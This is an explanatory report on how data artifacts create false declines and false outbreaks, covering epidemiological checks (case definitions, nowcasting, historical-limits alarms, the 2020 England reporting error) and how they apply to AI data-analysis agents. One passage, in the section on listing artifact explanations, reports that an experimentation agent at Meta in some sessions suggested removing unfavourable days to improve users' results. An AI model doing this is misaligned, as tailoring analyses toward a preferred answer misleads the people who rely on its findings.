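Checking totals catches a different kind of mistake. In a population table with rows for men, women and everyone, a program can check whether two of the rows add up to the third, which reveals that adding all three would count everyone twice. But a total is only useful if it is independent of the counts being checked. In a forum file of 300 messages sent from April to June, the monthly counts by thread date are 20, 50, 100, 80 and 50. They add up to 300, so the test passes even though the messages should be counted by the date they were sent. Comparing the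 June count of 50 with the 100 messages the forum's server sent that month would expose the error.

A unit check requires the unit to be stored with the column, so that software can refuse to add pounds to kilograms, or lakh to crore. The check doesn't help if the label is missing, and it makes things worse if the label is wrong.

### Evidence on such tests with agents

The best evidence on range tests comes from chemistry. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that screens crystal structures for materials that could capture carbon dioxide, using several programs to reject faulty structures. To test whether the agent would detect a malfunction in one of these programs, the researchers altered some of the results without causing an error message. In one set of batches, they gave 20 rejected files out of 200 the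 scores of accepted ones.

Four systems received a normal range for each count, such as the number of files a program rejected. These ranges were calculated from 500 random batches. Each system was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty batches it handled correctly and the share of normal batches it left alone.

A fixed rule that reran a program whenever a count was out of range raised many false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 without tools, given the same ranges, missed almost all the faults. An ordinary agent with tools scored 0.82. The full system, which had to review each step and rerun a sample of files whenever a count looked unusual, scored 0.92. So the range test worked best when an unusual count required an agent to investigate.

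The test favoured this method because every faulty batch had at least one count outside its normal range. It was also small, with 9 faulty batches and 15 normal ones, though the researchers ran each batch five times. More importantly, the agent could resolve a suspected fault by rerunning the program and getting the right result, whereas rerunning a query on a misread field produces the same number.

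Clinical trial reporting uses automatic checks of totals and percentages. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system in which a program recomputes every percentage as 100*n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of patients with some outcome and *N* is the denominator. Other rules check that categories add up and that counts of side effects are consistent. A language model can search the trial's plan and suggest items to review, but only a program or a person can decide that something is wrong.

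Suppose a report gives "45 (15.0%)" for a group of 300 patients. This passes the arithmetic test, since 45 is 15% of 300. But if only 250 of those patients took the drug, and the trial's plan called for using 250 as the denominator, the right figure is 18%. The arithmetic test can't detect this error, but the search of the trial's plan might.

*SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates simulated company data for testing agents, shows the same limit. The programs and data it generated for six simulated companies passed all nine kinds of deterministic check, such as whether references between tables were valid. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, still found errors of meaning where a program had to coordinate several columns, rows or tables. For example, 0.9% of the required outputs were missing.

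None of these experiments planted a wrong unit or a misleading date and counted how often a deterministic test caught it. An alarm would also leave open the hardest question, which is whether activity really fell or the agent misread the data. If a range test for the forum expects about 100 messages a month, the June count of 50 will fail it. A manager who sees that alarm beside the agent's report could easily take it as confirmation that activity has collapsed.

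## How do epidemiologists rule out false outbreaks?

When a health department sees a jump in reported cases, the disease may be no more common than before. People may have changed how they test for it, count it or report it. Epidemiologists therefore check the records before they look for a cause.

### Is it an outbreak at all?

CDC's *Lesson 6*, part of a training course for public health staff, defines an outbreak as more cases of a disease than expected in a given area or group over a particular period. In its 13-step process, investigators first prepare for field work, then establish that there is an outbreak, verify the diagnosis and write a case definition. They don't develop hypotheses about the cause until step seven. The order of the early steps can vary. According to the summary in *Ten Steps of a Field Investigation*, CDC's *Field Epidemiology Manual* puts the diagnosis first.

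The expected number usually comes from the previous few weeks or months, or from the same period in earlier years. But a count above that level doesn't prove there is an outbreak. CDC lists several reasons why reports can rise when illness hasn't:

- A new doctor, nurse or clinic reports cases more consistently, or the reporting procedure changes.
- Officials change the case definition.
- Publicity makes people more aware of the disease.
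- Laboratories adopt a better test, or make a mistake.
- The population grows, as in a college town or a resort.

If a town of 20,000 people normally has 10 cases a month and 10,000 students arrive, a rise to 15 cases is a 50% increase in the count, but the risk is still 5 per 10,000. *10 Steps of Outbreak Investigation* (Bancroft, 2024) gives trainees in Oregon nearly the same list under the heading "Don't be fooled by".

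Duplicates can also inflate a count, because one patient may have several positive tests. *An application of nowcasting methods*, a study of norovirus in England, kept only the first test from each patient's episode of infection. That requires a rule for when an episode ends. For COVID-19 in England, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) counts a repeat positive as a new case only if it comes more than 90 days after the person's last positive test. Under this rule, someone who tests positive in January, February and March counts as one case, even though a table may have three rows for them.

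To verify the diagnosis, investigators review the patients' symptoms and laboratory results, and often visit some of the patients. If the symptoms and results don't match, they ask a specialist to check how the laboratory did the tests. They also count how many patients had each symptom to see whether the overall pattern fits the disease.

A case definition is a fixed set of criteria for who counts as a case. It combines symptoms or test results with limits on time, place and person, and investigators have to apply it equally to everyone. It must not include the cause they want to test. If they suspect the west wing of a building, they can't define a case as an illness in someone who worked there, because then every case would come from the west wing. Many definitions also separate confirmed cases, which usually need a laboratory result, from probable and possible ones.

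An exercise in the course shows how much a definition's wording matters. In 1989, officials were investigating a new syndrome that caused severe muscle pain and a high count of one type of white blood cell. Their first definition required a count of at least 2,000. A later one lowered this to 1,000 but required pain bad enough to interfere with daily life. Four of the seven patients in the exercise meet each definition, but they are not the same four, so the totals alone would not show the change.

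### A hospital outbreak that probably wasn't whooping cough

CDC's *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis* (2007) describes a laboratory worker at a New Hampshire hospital who, in March 2006, had been having coughing fits followed by vomiting for three weeks. These are classic symptoms of pertussis, or whooping cough, and the hospital's test came back positive.

The test used PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The hospital's version looked for only one stretch. By early April, 15 more people in the same laboratory had a respiratory illness and a positive or unclear result. The hospital gave antibiotics to contacts, but more suspected cases appeared in other departments. In May, it began screening all staff for respiratory symptoms and testing those who had them. By June it had 134 suspected cases.

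A person counted as a suspected case if they had a cough with at least one classic symptom, or if they simply had a positive or unclear test. The test accounted for 98 of the 134. Other evidence pointed away from pertussis:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Growing the bacterium from 192 samples | None grew |
| Retesting 111 samples for two stretches of DNA | 1 positive, 24 indeterminate |
| Antibodies in 39 suspected cases not vaccinated during the outbreak | 1 positive, 1 intermediate, 37 negative |
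| Interviews with 120 suspected cases | 25 never had a cough |
| Records from the surrounding community | No increase in pertussis |

Culture, which means growing the bacterium, never gives a false positive, but it takes 7 to 14 days and detects at most 56% of infections. One negative culture therefore proves little, but many together are more persuasive. The 192 samples included some from 27 of the suspected cases. If all 27 had had pertussis, and culture had detected only 20% of infections, the chance of detecting none of them would have been 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2%.

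The screening probably made the false outbreak grow. Let *p* be the share of tested people who have the disease, *s* the share of them that the test detects, and *f* the share of healthy people who wrongly test positive. The chance that a positive result is right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a test detects 90% of real cases (*s*) and is wrongly positive for 10% of people without the disease (*f*). If a doctor tests only patients with an even chance of having pertussis, 90% of the positives are right. If a hospital tests 1,000 people with runny noses and 10 of them have pertussis, the test finds 9 real cases and 99 false ones, so about 8% of the positives are right. The New Hampshire hospital tested 978 people. A test that was wrongly positive or unclear 10% of the time would have produced about 98 cases among them even if nobody had pertussis. The hospital's true error rate is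 unknown, but it wouldn't have needed to be unusually high to produce a false outbreak.

The hospital treated all 978 people and sent them home until they tested negative, gave preventive antibiotics to another 1,311, and vaccinated 4,524 of its 6,289 staff.

CDC describes two similar episodes. At a children's hospital in Massachusetts, 36 staff tested positive for pertussis in 2006, but 33 of them had no classic symptom. Three laboratories tested six of the samples, and only one sample was positive in all three. In Tennessee in 2004, the investigation began with a real case, a five-week-old baby whose sample grew the bacterium. Health workers then evaluated 1,459 people and tested 317 of them by PCR. Of the 43 who were positive, only two had coughed for at least two weeks, and none of the other cultures grew the bacterium. Some people may well have had pertussis, since 4 of 11 PCR-positive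 patients also had antibodies that indicated a recent infection. CDC concluded that pertussis was unlikely to have been the main cause of the three outbreaks.

The same change in testing affects national figures. PCR's share of confirmed US pertussis cases rose from 12% in 1997 to 44% in 2005. The number of cases confirmed by PCR grew over those years, while the number confirmed by culture stayed stable. Better testing explains only part of the increase in reported cases, because CDC also lists real causes, including fading immunity in teenagers and adults. CDC advises culturing samples from at least some patients early in a suspected outbreak, and looking for other germs if the cultures are negative.

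### Three dates for one infection

Even a correctly diagnosed case can have several dates. The onset date is when symptoms began. UKHSA's *COVID-19 daily new cases* defines the specimen date as the date when the first sample that identified the infection was taken. The report date is when the record reached the surveillance system. If a person falls ill on 28 March, gives a sample on 31 March and has a result on file on 3 April, the case belongs to March by onset or specimen date but to April by report date.

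The onset date is usually closest to what epidemiologists want to know, but it is often missing. The norovirus researchers used specimen dates because their data had no onset dates. German officials counted COVID-19 hospital admissions by the date of the positive test, not the date of admission. A recent count could therefore be too low because reports were late, or because some people who had tested positive hadn't yet become ill enough to go to hospital.

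Struchen, Vial and Andersson (2017) point out in *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance* that most surveillance systems use the date they receive the data, partly because the date of the event is often unknown. Using the date of receipt makes a system worse at both detecting outbreaks and avoiding false alarms. But counts by onset or specimen date are subject to the same right truncation that made the forum appear to collapse.

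### Estimating the cases that haven't arrived

To correct for this, epidemiologists arrange the records in a reporting triangle. Each row is a week of onset, and each column is a delay. In this invented example, it is the end of week 5, and every case arrives within two weeks:

| Week of onset | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Count so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
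| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | – | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 48 | – | – | 48 | 120 |

The count so far suggests that the outbreak levelled off in week 4 and then fell by 40%. But weeks 1 to 3 are complete, and they show how reports normally arrive. Of their 190 cases, 76 (40%) arrived in the same week and 152 (80%) within one week. If *C*ₜ is the count so far for week *t*, *T* is the current week and *F*(*d*) is the fraction of cases that normally arrive within *d* weeks, the estimated total is

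$$\hat{N}_t = \frac{C_t}{F(T-t)}.$$

Week 4 has had one extra week for reports to arrive, so its estimate is 80 / 0.8 = 100. Week 5 has had none, so its estimate is 48 / 0.4 = 120, which means the outbreak is still growing.

Counting the same records by report date gives 66 for week 3, 84 for week 4 and 104 for week 5. These counts are complete and do rise, but each includes people who fell ill in three different weeks, so they lag behind the outbreak.

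Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate a nowcast. The method comes from insurance, where companies estimate the cost of accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, tested a version of it on German COVID-19 admissions and English norovirus cases, and it improved on the uncorrected counts in every case study. Many health agencies still publish uncorrected figures or leave out the latest days. UKHSA, for instance, treats the last five days of COVID-19 cases as incomplete and excludes them when it calculates the weekly change.

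Allowing for reporting delays can also help detect outbreaks. Struchen and colleagues simulated counts of cattle deaths based on Swiss records, then added simulated outbreaks. A method that accounted for the usual delay did about as well as it would have if every farmer had reported each death the same day.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that reports arrive at their usual speed. In the example, 48 reports in the first week could be 40% of 120 cases. If laboratories have become faster, the same 48 reports could be 60% of 80 cases, which would mean the outbreak has stopped growing. If laboratories are overwhelmed, the reports could be 30% of 160 cases. The formula gives 120 each time, so a change in reporting speed can create a false outbreak or hide part of a real one.

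*Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that delays changed over time in data from the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The reasons included escalating conflict, misclassified cases and later corrections to the records. The researchers therefore estimate the usual delay from a recent window, such as the last six to eight weeks, instead of the whole epidemic. A short window adapts faster, but it contains fewer cases, so the fractions are less certain. Tariq and colleagues also note that few cases are reported at weekends, which is one reason to use weekly totals.

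The estimate is also unreliable when few cases have been reported. If four reports have arrived and 40% usually have by then, the estimate is 10 cases, but a fifth report would raise it to 12.5. If none have arrived, the simple formula gives zero however many people are ill, so Johnson and colleagues then use a more complicated version. They also rerun the method using only the data available on earlier dates, compare each estimate with the final count, and use the past errors to put a range around the new estimate.

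All of this requires an event date and a report date for each case. If a table has only one date column, an analyst can't build a reporting triangle from it or tell from the table alone which of the two dates the column contains.

### The days England's cases tripled

The UK government reported 6,968 new COVID-19 cases on Friday 2 October 2020, 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday. Dawn ran the headline *Britain's coronavirus cases rise sharply to record level* (2020), although it explained in the article that the government blamed a reporting delay.

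Overnight on Friday 2 October 2020, Public Health England discovered that positive results weren't reaching its systems. According to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures. Baroness Harding, who ran the national contact-tracing service, explained the cause in a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament. As testing increased, some of the Excel files that carried results between systems exceeded their size limit, and the central system never received them.

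The government added the missing cases to Saturday's and Sunday's totals, and described them as "artificially high" in a dashboard note quoted by the Strathspey Herald. Without the late cases, the two days averaged about 10,000. Friday's figure had been 4,786 too low and should have been 11,754. The apparent tripling over the weekend was entirely an artifact. Cases had reached a real record, but it was reported late, since Friday's corrected figure was already far above the previous high of 7,143.

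The graph by specimen date had no such spike, because each late case was counted on the day of the swab. Harding wrote that officials' analysis already allowed for a lag in specimen dates, so it had missed only a small number of cases, and that the Chief Medical Officer's assessment of the epidemic hadn't substantially changed. About three-quarters of the missing cases (11,968) were due to appear between 30 September and 2 October, when counts by specimen date would have been incomplete anyway. But the usual correction would have underestimated those days, because it doesn't account for files that never arrive.

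The fault still did harm because contact tracers didn't receive the cases until 3 October, although everyone who tested positive got their result. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that tracers had reached 51% of these people by 9 a.m. on the day of his statement. By 12 October, the figure was 79%.

Even the official accounts give different dates. The dashboard's note gave specimen dates of 25 September to 2 October, while Harding's letter gave 24 September to 1 October for what were evidently the same cases. Perhaps one used specimen dates and the other report dates, but neither explains the difference.

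### Fewer and better alarms in New York City

Health departments that track many diseases can't investigate every increase by hand. New York City's monitors about 70, and since the early 2000s it has used a simple statistical alarm called the historical limits method. The method compares the number of cases diagnosed in the past four weeks with 15 earlier four-week periods. For each of the past five years, these are the same four weeks, the four before and the four after. If the earlier periods have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a current count *x* sets off an alarm when

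$$x > \mu + 2\sigma,$$

provided there are at least three cases. The department ran this every Monday for the whole city, its 5 boroughs and 42 neighbourhoods. The staff who reviewed the alarms received so many that they dismissed a lot of them without investigating.

*Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection* (Levin-Rector, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) traced false outbreaks to four biases, most of which come from comparing counts that don't mean the same thing.

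The current count included cases still awaiting investigation, while the old counts left out those that investigators had since rejected. If a disease is reported 20 times every month and half of the reports turn out to be something else, the old counts are 10 a month and the current count is always close to 20. The refined method counts nearly all reports in both periods, whatever investigators later decided.

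Long-term trends also caused false outbreaks. When cases of a disease rise slowly for years, the current count is above the five-year average even in an ordinary month. The researchers fitted a straight line to the weekly counts and removed the trend. Past outbreaks could instead hide a new one in the same season by raising the average. To prevent this, the refined method replaces any four-week count more than four standard deviations above average with the mean for the same weeks in the other years.

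Finally, reports arrived late. The median time from diagnosis to report was five days, but the original method analysed each period only two days after it ended. The refined method analyses the same four weeks again on each of the next four Mondays. The department also cut the list to the 35 diseases for which a timely alarm could lead to action, and it let reviewers raise the minimum number of cases for a neighbourhood.

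Levin-Rector and colleagues compared the two methods on these 35 diseases over 12 weeks in 2013. The refined method produced 74 alarms, and the original would have produced 134:

| Explanation for the alarm | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases in a neighbourhood to act on | 47 | 0 |
| Cases awaiting investigation | 21 | 0 |
| Rising trend in earlier years | 3 | 0 |
| Unusually high share of reports confirmed | 9 | 0 |
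| Late reports included | 0 | 17 |
| Past outbreaks removed | 0 | 2 |
| Falling trend removed | 0 | 1 |
| No known bias | 54 | 54 |
| Total | 134 | 74 |

The refined method dropped 80 alarms and added 20. Nine of the dropped alarms may have been real. In those nine cases, the total number of reports was normal but investigators had confirmed more of them than usual, which a count of all reports can't show.

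The researchers calculate that false alarms fell from 28% to 0%, excluding the 47 small neighbourhood alarms, and that missed clusters fell from 24% to 11%. These rates are less impressive than they look because the department had no independent list of real outbreaks, so the researchers counted an alarm as real if no known bias explained it. The refined method was built to remove those biases, so a false-alarm rate of zero was almost guaranteed. A later check, which waited for late reports and used only confirmed, probable and suspected cases, found two clusters that both methods had missed.

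The drop in the number of alarms is firmer evidence, and one case shows why it matters. On 24 June 2013, both methods flagged 11 cases of campylobacteriosis, a bacterial gut infection, in one neighbourhood. Eight were young children from Chinese-speaking families, and five of those had direct links to one of two local live-poultry markets. The department then gave the markets health information and alerted paediatricians. The cluster was one of 5 alarms that Monday with the refined method, but would have been one of 16 with the original.

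### Ranking millions of data points

Fixed thresholds become harder to use as the data grow. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects public health data from across the US, receives up to 5 million data points a day. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing its threshold by accident, 5 million data points would produce 5,000 false alarms. When the group rebuilt several existing alarm systems, they produced tens of thousands of alerts. On a quiet day, its reviewers also couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or the thresholds were badly set.

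The group's new system scores every data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, then lists the series with the highest scores first. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers use the list. They start at the top and continue until the entries are no longer interesting or time runs out. For each entry, they record the kind of event, its severity and whether the highlighted point was really its source.

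To help reviewers judge, the system shows each data series beside related ones. A county's series, for example, appears beside those for the other counties in its state and for the state as a whole. A spike in only one county might be a reporting error or a local outbreak, and a reviewer has to find out which. A spike in all of them is more likely to be a regional event, though a fault in the state's reporting system could look the same. The system also shows how a data point's score has changed as agencies revised their old figures.

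The researchers registered the design of the three-month evaluation in advance. They added three features one at a time: filters, summary panels that show where unusual values are concentrated, and the history of revisions. Each phase lasted three to four weeks. Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as before, and 5 times as many as with an earlier prototype that only listed the top-ranked series.

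The researchers measured the 54-fold gain against a dashboard on which reviewers searched raw data by hand and typically found one or two events per session. The paper's abstract, however, presents the gain as a comparison with traditional alert-based methods. The fivefold gain over the prototype is a fairer estimate of what the newer features added. The study had only three reviewers, and no group kept using the old tools, so practice or a busier season could explain part of the improvement.

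Speed also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The reviewers never corrected an event they had recorded with the new system, but made at least three corrections with the prototype. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that the reviewers rechecked their work less. In about 14% of the events, the highlighted point was only near the real source, and a person had to find the right one. The researchers think reviewers missed far more events than they misjudged, because events far down the list get no attention, but the researchers had no count of the missed events.

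## Which epidemiological checks carry over to AI analysts?

When recorded cases rise, epidemiologists have to find out whether more people are ill or only the records have changed. A manager has much the same problem when an AI agent reports a collapse in activity, and most of the epidemiologists' checks have a counterpart in data analysis. But nobody appears to have tested these checks directly on AI analysts. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* presents a conceptual framework for agents that would combine hospital reports, pharmacy sales and other signs of disease, but no trial of them. The case for borrowing the checks therefore rests on argument and on experiments that tested something similar.

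### Tracing records to their source

Just as outbreak investigators visit some of the patients, an agent can pick a few rows at random and open the original item behind each one, such as a message on a forum's website or a scanned invoice.

Checking a random sample of original records suits misread fields because a misreading usually affects many rows. In the forum, half of all messages go to threads from an earlier month. If an agent opens ten random messages, the chance that every message's `date` falls in the month it was sent is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A wrong unit affects every row, so one original record may be enough. Rare codes are harder to find this way, and looking at the most extreme values works better for them. In the CDC survey, 13 of the 10,023 entries were refusals coded as 7777, so ten random rows would include one only about 1% of the time.

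The agent has to check the source data, because rereading the same table repeats the mistake. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered what an agent's tools returned, for example by attaching a revenue figure to the wrong store, but left the source data unchanged. In one experiment, agents reviewed wrong results on 24 tasks, twice each. They got 47 of 48 answers right when the review gave them correct data, and none right when it gave them the same false labels.

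Telling an agent to verify its answer added little. On 118 tasks where only the first result was false, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 89% of the time with one attempt and 90% when it was also given its first answer and told to check it. Adding a checklist that included units, denominators and column meanings raised the rate to 97%, while starting again without seeing the first answer raised it to 100%. The tables had at most 12 rows, and the second attempt could usually get correct data, an advantage that an agent recounting a misread column doesn't have.

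### Defining the field before counting

An agent can write the equivalent of a case definition before its first query, stating what one row represents and what each field measures, including its unit, time zone and population. The execution contract that Dutta and Moharir tested contains some of this, but an agent can write its misreading into the contract. Adding a source for each statement would help readers see when the agent is guessing, as in "`date` is when the message was sent (source: column name)".

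Meta has an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of requests to the agent were questions about metrics and concepts. Three-quarters of these questions were about what a metric measures or how two similar metrics differ. The paper also reports that the agent gave better answers when it could read only documents that experts had vetted, but doesn't say how much better.

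*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging studies that fixes the outcome, the groups and the criteria for success before the agent sees any results. This prevents the agent from later switching to definitions that make the results look better. But it also preserves any mistake in the original definitions, so an agent that learns it misread `date` should write a new definition and recount every month with it.

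### Listing artifact explanations first

Like an epidemiologist checking for changes in testing or reporting, an agent that finds a decline can list the ways the records alone could have produced it and attach a test to each:

| Possible artifact in the forum data | What the agent would find |
|---|---|
| `date` belongs to the thread | Every message in a thread has the same date |
| Recent records are late | June's count rises when the agent repeats the query later |
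| The export left out a section | One section has no messages after a certain day |
| New software records messages differently | The fall begins on the day of the change |

When Chen and Arifuzzaman's scaffold made results worse, either its plan had mentioned a decision without settling it, or the agent had broken a rule in the plan. A list of artifacts to test for could fail in the same ways, so a program should confirm that the agent ran each test.

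Agents can work through such a list quickly. When someone asked Meta's agent about an odd metric, the agent found in ten minutes that the metric was double-counted on days when experiment versions changed. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using this speed to try to disprove findings, not just to produce more of them.

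But the person who asked Meta's agent already knew that something was wrong. *InquiTree* (2026) tested whether agents would notice problems themselves by occasionally giving them plausible but false experimental results. The agents recognised these at close to chance level even when asked about each result separately, and they could do worse in the middle of a research task. The list should therefore be compulsory for every reported change, even when the agent suspects nothing.

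The check for artifacts should also apply equally to welcome and unwelcome results. Some of Meta's users asked the agent for a valid reason to remove a day that spoiled their result, and in some sessions the agent suggested removing unfavourable days. A list of possible artifacts could easily provide excuses for such removals.

### Counting by two dates

If the forum's table has a second column for when people sent each message, the agent can count by both dates at once:

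| Thread opened | Sent in April | Sent in May | Sent in June | Total by thread date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| March | 30 | 20 | – | 50 |
| April | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| May | – | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| June | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| Total by message date | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The bottom row answers the manager's question: people sent 100 messages every month. The false decline appears only in the last column.

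If the message date is missing, the agent can correct the counts as epidemiologists correct for late reports. It needs to know how quickly threads normally fill up, which it could learn from saved copies of the table. April's threads had 50 messages at the end of April, 80 at the end of May and 100 at the end of June. If later threads fill up at the same speed, the estimates are

$$\text{June: } \frac{50}{0.5} = 100, \qquad \text{May: } \frac{80}{0.8} = 100.$$

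The false decline disappears again. But these figures estimate how many messages each month's threads will eventually receive, not how many people sent that month. The two match only because the forum's activity is steady. Suppose people had sent half as many messages in June, spread over new and old threads in the usual proportions. The counts by thread date would be 90, 65 and 25, and the correction would turn them into 90, 81 and 50. June's fall would be visible, but April and May would also seem to have declined. Without saved copies or another source for the shares, the agent can't make the correction.

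Agents don't reliably do this unprompted. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of time-series analysis, reports that agents sometimes read the wrong timestamps and compute the wrong time windows. The review in KDnuggets' delivery example also missed the false speed-up. A program that prints the two-date table whenever the data contain two dates would be safer.

Meta's agent already takes a related precaution by checking which dates have data and then requesting results for only those dates. This prevents it from mistaking a missing day for a bad one, but it wouldn't reveal that `date` belongs to the thread.

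### Checking who reports and the denominator

Reported cases can rise because more clinics send reports. An agent can check for the same kind of problem by printing how many rows went into each average or rate and how many it dropped, then comparing the dropped rows with the rest.

In KDnuggets' test, the model was asked whether height helps Olympic athletes win medals. It compared average heights and answered "barely". But the height was blank in 226 of the 352 rows, and the software dropped those rows without warning. The remaining 126 rows were a poor sample. Athletes with a recorded height had won a medal 54% of the time, compared with 23% for the others, largely because the file's newest rows all had heights and mostly belonged to medallists. When the model reviewed the answer in a new session, it overlooked the blanks, introduced a wrong average and concluded that height did seem to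 matter.

In the forum, the agent could count threads as well as messages. Suppose ten threads open every month, but when messages are grouped by thread date, the average falls from ten messages per thread in April to five in June. If only the newest threads are short of replies, the agent should suspect a problem with the dates before concluding that users are posting less.

The same check can reveal that two groups come from different sources. If most patients in a brain-imaging study had their scans at one hospital and most healthy volunteers at another, a difference between scanners can look like an effect of the disease. Wei and colleagues found that language models acting as judges endorsed such findings even when given evidence of the problem. They therefore leave the decision to a program, which rejects a finding if the groups differ in a recorded site or scanner variable that the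 analysis left out.

### Comparing with a series that should not move

The New Hampshire hospital's suspected pertussis outbreak looked less likely because pertussis cases had not increased in the surrounding community. An agent can similarly compare its finding with a separate record of the same activity, such as the number of people who logged in to the forum. It can also use a negative control, which means running the same analysis on something that shouldn't change.

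Suppose the forum's software also posts one automatic notice a day, always in a thread that opened in January. It posted 91 notices from April to June, but counting by `date` puts all of them in January. Software writes these notices, so a change in how much people write can't explain the discrepancy.

The control has to go through the same steps as the real analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated scientific findings, where selecting results can create false positives that a simpler control would miss. An agent that counted the notices from the server's log would find one a day but learn nothing about the `date` column.

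A negative control can't detect a constant unit error, because a series that shows no change in pounds also shows none in kilograms. Detecting the error takes a positive control, which is a result the agent should be able to reproduce, such as last year's audited total. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), which describes an AI system for clinical evidence, uses both kinds of control. Its positive controls test whether the system recovers well-established relationships, and its negative controls test how often the system finds an effect between unrelated things.

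Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence that such controls expose weak judgement. They made 150 flawed claims, some with randomly shuffled patient labels, so that any apparent effect was noise. The comparison methods, which included model judges and simple significance rules, accepted 23% to 38% of these claims, while the researchers' own fixed rules accepted at most 3%. This low rate is partly expected, because the rules target the same flaws that the researchers built into the claims. The rules were also strict, and the system accepted at most 61% of findings supported by the scientific literature.

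### Asking the data's owner

Sometimes the agent could find out what a field means by asking the person who maintains the table a short question. For the forum, it could ask, "Is `date` when the message was sent or when its thread opened?"

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to let an agent ask one clarifying question. In 51 tasks, five agents had to build a model to predict a particular column. The researchers renamed that column `val_1` or `val_2`, gave a plausible decoy column the other name, and asked the agents to predict the "value". When the agents couldn't ask a question, they chose the decoy in 39% to 63% of tasks and almost never mentioned the ambiguity in their final answers. When they could ask one question of a second model that had the answer, they chose the decoy in 2% to 24% of tasks.

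Knowing when to ask was harder. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the tasks with ambiguous columns and in none of the tasks with clear ones. But under the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked in a separate set of tasks that left out how the work would be scored. Prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask about matters of style or things they had already been told. Agents also have an obvious reason to ask about a column named `val_1`, but not about one named `date`.

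*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives a rule for when a system should ask a clarifying question. The system runs the query under different readings of the question and the data. It asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the answer, and it stops once every remaining reading gives the same answer. For example, an agent that has to report an average weight in kilograms needs to ask whether the column is in pounds or kilograms. It doesn't need to ask if it only has to say which of two groups is heavier on average, because the unit doesn't change the answer.

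On 120 simulated sales tasks, a system that asked about everything asked four questions per task, and 79% of them made no difference. The rule needed fewer than one question per task on average and always led to the right answer. A system that just ran one query was wrong in 580 of 1,920 runs. But the rule works only if the user answers truthfully and the true reading is on the list. For example, an agent won't ask whether `date` belongs to the thread if that reading isn't on its list.

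### Ranking findings and the value of an alarm

A company with many agents has to decide which findings people should review. The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common the problem is, as it does in outbreak detection.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 100 rest on a misread field. A check detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound findings. It raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of the flagged findings rest on a misreading. Another 20 misreadings get through among the 830 findings it doesn't flag. Benchmarks suggest that misread fields plausibly account for about 2% to 16% of all answers, and the same check would perform very differently across that range:

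| Findings with a misread field, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Misreadings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 160 | 128 | 84 | 60% | 32 |

A second check can help if its errors are independent of the first's. With 100 misreadings and two equally good checks, both would flag 64 misreadings and 9 sound findings, so 88% of the findings flagged by both would be misreadings. However, requiring both checks to flag a finding would miss 36 misreadings, compared with 20 for one check alone. If both checks rely on the column name, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence of a misreading.

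False alarms can be worth accepting. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to look for infections after surgery. It found every infection and reduced manual screening by 66%, although it correctly ruled out infection in only 69.4% of the patients without one. If staff read only the records it flagged, these figures imply that about one in seven flagged patients had an infection.

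Ranking can also direct people to errors without flagging everything. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts clinical trial results into a table and uses disagreement between agents to choose which cells a person should check. These cells made up 15.6% of the table but contained 40% of its errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells raised it to 93.0%. The other 60% of the errors were in cells the system did not select.

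For misread fields, the ranking could depend on how much another reading would change the conclusion and how much harm a mistake would do. The forum's decline would rank high because it disappears if `date` means something else. But Joshi and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely on the ranking and stop after several uninteresting entries, so people should also review a random sample of the low-ranked findings.

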